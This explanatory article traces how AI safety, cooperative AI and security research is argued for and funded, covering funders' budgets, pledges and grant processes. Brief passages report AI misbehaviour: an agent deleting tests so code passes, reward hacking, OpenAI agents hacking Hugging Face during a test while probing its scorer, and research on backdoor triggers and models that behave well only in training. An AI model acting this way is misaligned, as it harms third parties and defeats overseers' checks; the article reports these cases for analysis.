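# How AI organisations and funders argue and pay for long-term safety, cooperation and security research

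## Who funds safety and security research on advanced AI?

Research on the safety and security of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) looks for ways to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm, and to keep those systems out of the hands of thieves and saboteurs. Universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies carry it out. Outside the companies, much of the money comes from a small circle of foundations and wealthy donors and, increasingly, from charities that hold shares in AI companies. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers-advice charity. In 2026 one foundation alone, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion. (Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there; the guide discloses both.)

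### What the money pays for

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, through their own behaviour or through misuse. For example, researchers might check before a chatbot's release whether it will give a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. In a March 2026 update on its foundation, OpenAI included independent testing, industry standards and foundational research in this category. Some safety research concerns products already on sale, while long-term safety research is aimed at systems more capable than any in use when the funder pays for the work.

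Alignment is the branch of safety research aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer as well as producing text) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. No tests fail, but the program is still broken. Alignment researchers try to understand why training produces such behaviour and how to prevent it.

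Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems, and people acting through them, can reach and keep mutually beneficial outcomes. For example, a buyer and a seller might each send an AI agent to haggle, and the agents' bluffing might sink the deal even though both owners would have accepted the same price. Better alignment would not have prevented this, because each agent was already serving its owner faithfully.

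AI security protects AI systems from theft, tampering and leaks. The things to protect include the infrastructure that runs a model and the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training. An intruder who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's permission. AI for cyber defence, by contrast, uses AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in other software. For example, a model might read the code behind a hospital's records, find a flaw and draft a patch.

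### Why a market may underfund it

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. A published method for catching a deceptive model is close to a public good, because any developer can read the paper and the public is safer whether or not it paid for the research.

A hypothetical $10 million safety study would save each of ten companies $3 million, or $30 million in total. But a company that paid for the study alone would spend $10 million to save $3 million, so each does better to wait for another to fund it. If they all wait, the study never happens. Underfunding is worse when accidents would hurt people outside the industry, because that harm doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Delays also discourage safety work. A company that holds a model back for six months of testing loses sales, perhaps to a rival that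 did not wait, while everyone shares the benefit of what it learns.

In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) justify more than $125 million of OpenAI Foundation grants for open scientific datasets on the ground that no single institution may have enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. Their colleague Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, makes a similar argument about AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that companies already invest heavily in the safety of their models, but he also wants independent institutions to evaluate those models, public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, and alignment science that helps the whole field.

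The argument for outside funding does not apply equally to all safety research. Developers will pay for a good deal of alignment work themselves, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. They also have an obvious motive to guard their models' weights. Zaremba similarly acknowledges that large companies can buy their own cyber defence, so the foundation expects to put significant resources into organisations that cannot. The case for outside money is therefore strongest where rivals could copy the results for free or where the harm would fall on third parties. It is also strong for outside checks on a developer, which are much less useful if the developer controls their budget. This reasoning does not establish how large the funding shortfall is.

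### Four kinds of payer

Foundations and individual donors supply the largest sums. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Schmidt Sciences does the same for Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors and recommends grants to them, so most of the money it directs belongs to those donors.

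Pooled funds collect money from several donors and let a small team choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the older ones, made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million from 2017 onwards, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. That averages roughly $43,000 a grant. In regranting, the funder gives a budget to another person or organisation, which then picks the grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, built on money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, does some regranting. Around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve quick grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is also a regranting platform, and its bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, is a detailed survey of who gives what.

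AI companies and their foundations also fund this research. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is by far the richest of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million in October 2023, but Manifund judges that the fund is now winding down. In October 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia promised computing time that it values at $250 million, over five years, for research in the United Kingdom on the safety and security of AI agents.

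Governments fund this research in partnership with the other three types of funder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In 2026, the British research agency ARIA joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a request for proposals (a public call in which funders name topics and a budget and invite applications) worth up to $10 million, on the safety of many AI agents acting together. Joint funds like these make it harder to separate money by type of funder. According to Manifund, the Alignment Project publishes no breakdown by funder, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the £27 million comes from companies.

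### How much they give

Manifund lists thirteen funders. These are the nine that it expects to give $20 million or more to AI safety in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B (forecast) | The foundation's own plan for the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | Extrapolation from $130M+ of grants in preparation |
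| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (target) | Hiring material that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M (ceiling) | An "up to" figure that also covers causes other than AI |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M (target) | A job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (forecast) | Its own expectation for its first round |
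| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (unpublished) | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | Guesswork; the 2026 calls published no totals |

The funders' own statements firmly support only some of these figures. Coefficient's announcement supports the $1 billion, but gives a figure lower than $409 million for 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is less certain. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that more than $130 million in resilience grants was close to completion, which would include work on biology, cyber defence and young people, but he gave no total for the year. The other rows depend on the bulletin's reading of fund pages, forum posts and job adverts, some of which have disappeared.

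A few figures in the table look too high. The Astralis advert, as quoted by Manifund, mentions "mobilizing" about $100 million in 2026 and sets a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, which suggests that the 2026 figure is money raised. The bulletin lists $40 million in 2026 giving for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but a separate database run by Manifund lists $25 million. Estimates also change a lot between editions. An earlier *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled the first-half rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million, which gives about $354 million for the year. The table now lists $200 million.

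With those cautions, the thirteen rows total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The field's funding is less diverse than it looks from the list of names, because Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also pays for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and is one of the donors to Lightcone Commons.

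### Promised, approved, paid

A pledge is a general promise of money, a commitment is money approved for a named grant, and a disbursement is money paid out. News reports often use the words interchangeably, although the amounts can differ by billions.

By December 2025, the OpenAI Foundation had promised $25 billion for health research and AI resilience (its name for society's capacity to withstand AI's risks), but Associated Press (2025) noted that it had not given a timetable. A year later, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from TMTPost. Even if all these grants count towards the pledge, the foundation had committed only 4% of it.

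Much of the money from OpenAI's nonprofit foundation goes to causes other than AI safety. Its tax filing for 2025 shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Manifund lists the foundation's AI safety giving for that year as zero.

Pledged money may arrive slowly or not at all. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million to a new safety fund in September 2026, over "three to seven years", which works out at between about €7 million and €17 million a year. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website. The largest pledges are of shares, so their value is not fixed.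 WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven co-founders of Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock-market listing.

Commitments are firmer, but a funder can still withdraw them. On 3 October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the unpaid remainder of a grant recommendation because of public statements by the intended recipient. It had published the recommendation three days earlier.

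### Why the totals disagree

Sources give at least four figures for Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training, fellowships, events and new organisations that enable more people to do the research). The foundation's public grants database lists 189 grants totalling $324 million from a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. The database also lists 43 grants totalling $85 million from a second fund, for opportunities in global catastrophic risks, and Manifund adds the two totals to get $409 million. 80,000 Hours reports "over $400 million", a figure that Coefficient shared privately, with no breakdown.

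Coefficient's figure of $351 million is based on the kind of work each grant pays for, while the database classifies grants by fund, so the totals are not strictly comparable. The database is also incomplete. Manifund searched it for three large awards that Coefficient had announced in 2026 and found none of them: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation; more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that would draw mathematicians into safety work. If similar gaps exist for 2025, $324 million is too low even for the one fund. The $409 million could be too high, since a fund for catastrophic risks in general may well support work that is not about AI.

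The database's totals for past years also change. The second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million in mid-September 2026 to $85 million a month later, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

The apparent growth in funding depends on which earlier figure is compared with the $1 billion forecast for 2026. Starting from the table's $409 million, funding grows about 2.4 times. Coefficient's own count rises from $351 million to more than $1 billion, or at least 2.8 times. The second comparison is better because it covers the same categories of work in both years, although it still compares money already committed with a forecast.

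Adding funders' totals together can count the same money twice. In 2025, Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants to others. The Long-Term Future Fund is also spending about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the broad picture. In-kind gifts can matter more. The bulletin's table leaves out Nvidia's gift of computing time, which at face value would be worth $50 million a year and put Nvidia seventh.

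Estimates of funding over the field's whole history are even less precise. Manifund's grants database lists $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders since 2007, while 80,000 Hours' best guess is under $5 billion in philanthropic money by mid-2026. Neither figure includes what frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) spend on salaries and computing for their own safety teams.

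## Why pay for safety research before the danger arrives?

In 2015 hardly anyone was paying for research on the dangers of AI systems that did not yet exist. The argument for funding this research is that advanced AI could do severe harm, the methods that would prevent the harm take years to develop, and few people are working on them, so a dollar spent now does more good than a dollar spent later.

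*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), warned that people might use an advanced system as a weapon or a tool of social control, or that its makers might lose control of it. To explain loss of control, the foundation drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gives the example of a factory-managing AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. Such a system could pursue exactly the goal its makers gave it and still cause a disaster, because they specified the wrong goal. Open Philanthropy called this argument highly speculative and listed ways it might fail. For example, developers might build powerful tools that only analyse and advise long before they build systems that act on their own. The foundation still thought that great uncertainty, combined with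 very large stakes, favoured preparing.

Early funding makes sense only if some of the research can't be hurried. Otherwise, a donor in 2015 could have invested the money, waited until the danger was clearer, and then bought ten years of research in one. But students need years to become researchers, and one result often has to exist before the next can build on it. Open Philanthropy thought a mature research effort might have to be under way years before advanced AI arrived.

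The third step was easy to document. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical work on smarter-than-human AI, took in $1.24 million in 2014. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, had a budget of about $1 million. Few of the people doing this work had much expertise in machine learning.

Open Philanthropy itself raised the main objection to funding safety research early, which was that the work might turn out to be redundant. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that other people might do the most important work once the danger was close and easier to understand.

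### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little money and labour they receive relative to their importance) and tractability (how much difference extra work could make). Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation at the time, applied all three criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 post with the same title as the earlier report.

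Karnofsky judged importance by expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A 10% chance cuts the stakes to a tenth, but he thought they were still larger than for any American policy cause the foundation had looked at. The 10% was his estimate of the chance of the technology, not of a disaster. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely overall, since people would take measures to prevent one, and said the people he consulted disagreed very widely about this.

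Karnofsky considered the work neglected because he knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale, Elon Musk, who was by then putting his effort into OpenAI. Karnofsky acknowledged that he might be wrong, because several well-funded AI companies had expressed an interest in reducing the risks and might end up doing everything a foundation could.

His biggest reservation had long been tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a hundred years away and might by then look nothing like the systems of 2016. He changed his mind because he came to think it might arrive within 20 years, which would make existing methods more likely to carry over, and because researchers had shown him technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived. Even if the research led nowhere, the money would still have increased the number of people able to work on the problem later.

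The three criteria are less independent than they look. A field may receive little money because donors have overlooked it, or because nobody has found anything useful to do there. Donors need evidence on tractability to tell which it is. Karnofsky's evidence was mostly the judgement of technical advisers, and he worried that he was listening to an echo chamber. He also worried about doing harm, because publicity about AI risk had already produced exaggerated press coverage, which he feared would lead to premature regulation. He saw few projects that were ready for money, so his "bet" in 2016 was mainly one of senior staff time.

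### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the first grants

The first organised campaign for this research had begun 16 months earlier. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston led by the physicist Max Tegmark, gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the conference. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind and research directors from Google and Microsoft. Three of the four main sessions covered jobs and the economy, law and ethics, and how and when human-level AI might come. In the other, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", speakers including Bostrom and Musk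 discussed what might happen if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly.

An open letter followed within days. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The list on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now has 11,251 names. Early signatories included the leading machine learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

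The letter calls for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and does not mention extinction or loss of control. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not tell how many signatories thought loss of control worth researching. The many signatures are good evidence that the field accepted reliability and social effects as proper research subjects, but much weaker evidence that it shared Bostrom's fears.

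The more ambitious claims were in an attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It lists short-term topics, including unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and separately lists topics for systems that might one day surpass people at most mental tasks. Four technical problems appear on both lists. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means checking that a system which meets its specification does not still behave badly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could repeatedly empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt. Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control means that people can still correct it or switch it off once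 it is running.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared paying for long-term safety research to buying home insurance. They argued that a modest investment is justified if the chance of building the AI systems the research concerns is not negligible, just as people insure their homes even though a fire is unlikely. They added that experts had wrongly dismissed technologies before, as when the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of atomic power "moonshine" in 1933.

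The insurance analogy is limited because a policy pays out if the house burns down, while a research programme may produce nothing of use. People remember Rutherford's dismissal partly because he was wrong, and plenty of other technologies that experts dismissed never arrived. The most important limit is that the argument supports only a modest investment. It fits the sums of 2015 much better than a budget of $1 billion a year, which would require either a higher probability of disaster or better evidence that the research works.

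On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. He said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). FLI issued a request for proposals and planned to spend $6 million of the gift in the first round. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in all.

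Open Philanthropy followed the applications to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) closely and concluded that $6 million would not fund all the good proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why it added $1,186,000. FLI's call for proposals was the first formal one in the field, and the foundation feared that rejection would put strong academics off safety research for good. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning projects, roughly one in eight of the applicants, which would share about $7 million.

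The projects covered as broad a range of topics as the letter. Three looked for ways AI systems could learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Others studied how a system might explain its decisions, how it should act in situations its designers did not foresee, and how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. A MIRI project studied how to align superintelligent systems. The sums were mostly small. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of human control over autonomous weapons and $1.5 million for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

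Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew after FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the method behind most of the progress at the time, was under-represented among the winners.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the grant two years later. Grantees had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before the foundation added its money. Six of those had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Many projects were running on about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would expect a single graduate student to cost.

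The same review gives reasons to doubt the most obvious evidence that the field was short of money, which is that applicants requested $100 million against a budget of $7 million. The foundation had grown more worried that some academics were calling their work safety research when they would have done it anyway. Another eight grants had gone to people who would probably have pursued similar projects without them. These people were in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good and had close ties to the foundation. The applications show that academics were willing to take the money, but they are weaker evidence of how much new safety research it would fund.

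### Safety as ordinary machine learning

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, was one of the experts who assessed the proposals. A year after the grants, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made a case for safety research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that did not rely on superintelligence. They wrote that most public discussion dwelt on extreme scenarios, which led to imprecise speculation. They focused instead on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that arises from poor design.

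"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example and sorts the robot's possible accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have given it the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for speed might knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong. The robot may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or bring habits that were harmless in an office to a factory floor, where they might be dangerous (distributional shift).

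The paper then treats each of these as a technical problem. For example, the designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains thousands of things that a robot could break, and nobody can list them all. A more general solution is to penalise any change to the room, measured as the distance between its present and starting states. But then the robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. So the designer might compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, "doing nothing" could mean dropping it. Researchers could test each of these proposals in a simulated room that same year.

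The paper partly answered Karnofsky's old doubt about tractability, and he added a link to it to his post that June. It also made the subject easier for machine-learning researchers to take up, because they did not have to believe in superintelligence first. But companies have their own reasons to fix such faults in their products, so the case for donor funding also depended on the claim that the same faults would become more serious as systems grew more capable and autonomous. Amodei and colleagues expected this, but their example of a cleaning robot was not evidence for it.

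*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces AI safety with the list from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, alongside a later survey that widens safety to include monitoring and effects on society. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original definitions with real cases and looked for difficulties that such frameworks handle poorly.

### Overpopulation on Mars

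The best-known critic of early safety work was Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview republished as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People may one day colonise and overcrowd the planet, he said, but that is no reason to work on the problem now. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how anyone could usefully work on something so distant. He did not want to forbid the research, and according to Fortune (2016), he told a conference that he had no objection to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

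Ng's remark combines a forecast that the danger is centuries away with the point that researchers cannot study a system that does not exist, because they don't know how it will work or fail. The second point is more serious because it would hold even if the danger were only 20 years away.

The funders responded to the forecast by saying that they did not need to know when advanced AI would come. Ng's argument required confidence that it was far off, but a reasonable chance that he was wrong was enough for theirs. Their reasoning works if the stakes are as high as they believed, although on its own it would justify preparing for almost any imaginable disaster.

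The reply to the objection about method was that some of the faults would appear in simple systems first. Karnofsky thought that early work might solve the problem directly, provide a step towards a solution, or create a group of people who already understood the problem when it became urgent. Open Philanthropy added that some of the research would also help with nearer-term problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

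Later events have settled part of this dispute. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A researcher at Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, helped to investigate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also took part and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. This is close to what Amodei and colleagues had called reward hacking, and it required no consciousness or malice, which Ng had treated as the thing to worry about. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, and "hundreds of years" is no longer a plausible estimate of the time before AI agents do unintended harm. Whether they will cause a catastrophe is still an open question.

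Whether the money had to come as early as 2015 is less clear. Much of the technical programme in the priorities document concerned formal proofs about systems made of separate, well-defined parts. Today's leading models are large neural networks that gain their abilities through training and do not divide so neatly. The first grant round included little work on deep learning, although that was the technology that mattered. Open Philanthropy's worry that others would do the work later has also partly come true, since AI companies now employ their own alignment researchers. Ng was wrong that there was nothing useful to do, but much of the early work concerned the wrong kind of system. The best remaining defence of the earliest grants is that they drew people into the field, although this benefit is the hardest to measure.

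### What a hundredfold rise in spending does to the argument

Of the original premises, the neglect of safety research has changed the most. Annual giving was about $9 million in 2017 and is heading for more than $1 billion. How much this matters depends on how quickly extra research becomes less valuable as spending rises.

A common assumption is that returns to research spending are logarithmic. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that this holds for fields made up of many unrelated problems, and cites drug approvals and the history of research as support. The intuition is that nobody knows in advance how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem is equally likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million, between $10 million and $100 million, or between $100 million and $1 billion to solve. Then each tenfold increase in spending adds the same chance of solving it,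 although each increase costs ten times as much as the one before.

In symbols, if R is the money spent and B the benefit, then B = k log R + c, where k and c are constants. The benefit of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/R, so it is 100 times greater at $10 million a year than at $1 billion. An extra $1 million raises a $10 million budget by 10%. Getting the same benefit from a $1 billion budget also takes a 10% increase, which is $100 million.

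On these assumptions, an extra dollar for AI safety does 99% less good than it did in 2015, so a donor in 2026 can't simply repeat the argument that hardly anyone is working on the problem. Further funding could still be worthwhile. If a dollar once did a thousand times as much good as the donor's next-best option, it would still do ten times as much. The value of k may also have changed. It stands for everything that makes research valuable apart from the amount already spent, such as the probability of a disaster and the chance that today's research will apply to the systems that cause it. The figures below are invented to show how large a drop such changes would have to offset.

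| What changes between 2016 and 2026 | Value of an extra dollar in 2026, compared with 2016 |
|---|---|
| Spending rises from $10M to $1B a year | 1/100 |
| The estimated chance of catastrophe also rises, from 2% to 20% | 1/10 |
| The share of research that applies to the dangerous systems also rises, from 10% to 50% | 1/2 |

A higher estimate of the risk can't always close the gap. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in 2016 can raise that estimate at most tenfold, to 100%. Nearer danger helps mainly through the last row, because researchers can now run experiments on systems that resemble the ones they fear, but it also leaves them less time to use the results.

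How quickly extra spending loses value matters as much. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square root of spending, a hundredfold rise in spending makes that dollar worth only ten times less. No one has measured this relationship for AI safety. The example also uses annual budgets, although the formula strictly calls for all the resources invested. Using annual budgets is reasonable only if each year brings its own opportunities and later spending cannot make up for missed ones. The neglectedness calculation therefore depends on the assumption that research takes time.

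### The case in 2026

Funders now put more weight on the need for time than on the shortage of money. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need "calendar time" to hire, expand and make plans, so money today is worth more than money in two years. For example, if a good research group of 10 people is funded now and can double in size each year while still working well, it will have 40 people in two years. If the donor waits two years, the group will still have 10 people, and no amount of money could expand it to 40 overnight.

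The foundation has two reasons for hurrying. Its head of AI safety grantmaking now thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, partly because of rapid progress in AI agents that write software. It also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them well. The logarithmic formula supports the second reason, because it implies that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much before a tenfold rise in spending as after it.

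The calendar time that research takes is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show how large the budget should be. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. Where people are scarce, extra money may just raise salaries. Short timelines also weaken the case for some of the slow field-building that Karnofsky recommended in 2016, because a doctorate that begins in 2026 will do little about a danger that arrives in 2028. Coefficient hedges by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while its other teams cover a range of dates.

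Resolution, the new alignment organisation that Coefficient funds, may make the shortage of researchers less of a constraint. Its founders claim that the best AI systems can now make "nontrivial theoretical progress", and that it is therefore time to automate alignment research. They favour theory because it gives researchers more ways to check whether an answer is right. Researchers can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, but a model can improve its score on an experimental benchmark without becoming any safer. If the founders are right, donors can buy computing time to do research, and the value of extra money will fall more slowly than it did when every project needed another scarce researcher.

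The claim comes from an organisation that is hiring and expects to raise more money, and its founders present the work partly as a way to discover why alignment is hard. Proofs also have a weakness, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described in 2015. A theorem about an AI system shows that the system will meet certain requirements if certain assumptions hold. It doesn't help if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements leave out something people care about, and an AI that writes proofs faster does not remove either problem.

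Automation also brings back the old argument for waiting. If AI systems keep getting better at research, a dollar of computing time will buy more alignment theory in 2028 than in 2026, so donors might do better to hold on to their money. Resolution answers that superintelligence could arrive in the next few years and that developers are moving very fast. As in 2015, the case for spending now depends on a forecast, but this time it is the funders whose argument requires the danger to be close.

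## How do foundations and donors choose what to fund?

A donor who accepts the case for spending now still has to decide whom to fund, which is unusually hard in AI safety because results are difficult to measure. A malaria charity can count infections in the villages it serves, but the number of alignment papers a donor has funded doesn't show that a catastrophe has become less likely.

Funders rely on judgement, and they differ mainly in whose judgement they use. Coefficient Giving employs full-time staff to investigate grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits a temporary panel for each round and uses an algorithm to combine the panellists' opinions. Some smaller funds let one trusted person approve a grant within days.

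### How Coefficient Giving investigates a grant

Coefficient grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

Its grantmakers review applications, usually submitted in response to a published call, and renew grants to organisations they already support. They also look for gaps in the field and recruit people to fill them. In 2026 they shifted their effort towards recruiting founders, and closed an open call to make time for it.

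Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), a request for proposals, describes how the foundation handles applications. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the foundation aimed to reply within two weeks. If it was interested, they then sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, those documents and a short video call would probably be enough. For a larger one, the investigator would also discuss the biggest doubts with the applicant. The foundation hoped to decide within about two months of the application, and it paid only after legal checks. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing bills to a new research institute.

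The call listed 21 research areas in five groups. The foundation marked eight areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar in three others.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example of a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and stress-testing models | 5 | 4 | 0 | Plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model, then test whether standard safety training removes it |
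| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Find out what leads a model to behave well in training so that it can pursue another goal later |
| Looking inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 | Use a model's internal activity to catch it taking a harmful action |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in testing |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Develop an entirely new plan for aligning superintelligent systems |

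Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of research areas leaned towards those its evaluators knew, and did not claim that these were the most important. Most of the areas it favoured involved experiments on existing language models. It set a high bar for new model designs that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on AI risk, and new plans for superintelligence, probably because a small team can judge a proposed experiment more reliably than a proposed theory. But favouring familiar areas puts good ideas at a disadvantage if nobody on the team knows the subject.

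A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator who wants to make it. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants that are clearly above its bar. It approved $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after first speaking with the founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman.

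When a grant comes up for renewal, Coefficient often asks whether the organisation could do more with a bigger budget, including more computing and higher salaries. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million covers two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, won a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four. A funder has its best evidence at renewal, because it can see what the grantee did with the last grant. Renewals also favour organisations that Coefficient already knows.

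Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building more than doubled from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams. If they commit the $1 billion expected for 2026, they will average about $23 million each.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, the alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to the entire field in 2024. According to Resolution, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. In 2025, Coefficient had allowed itself about two months to decide on grants that were usually below $5 million.

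Coefficient's base grant to Resolution is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing. A new organisation can't usefully spend $160 million before it has a staff. If Resolution fails to recruit, Coefficient can spend up to $52 million on something else.

These conditions protect Coefficient against paying for researchers who never join. They offer less protection against research that doesn't work, because an organisation can hire well and use a lot of computing without making progress on alignment. Research milestones would have been hard to write because Resolution counts evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result, and a grant that paid only for solutions would discourage it from reporting such evidence.

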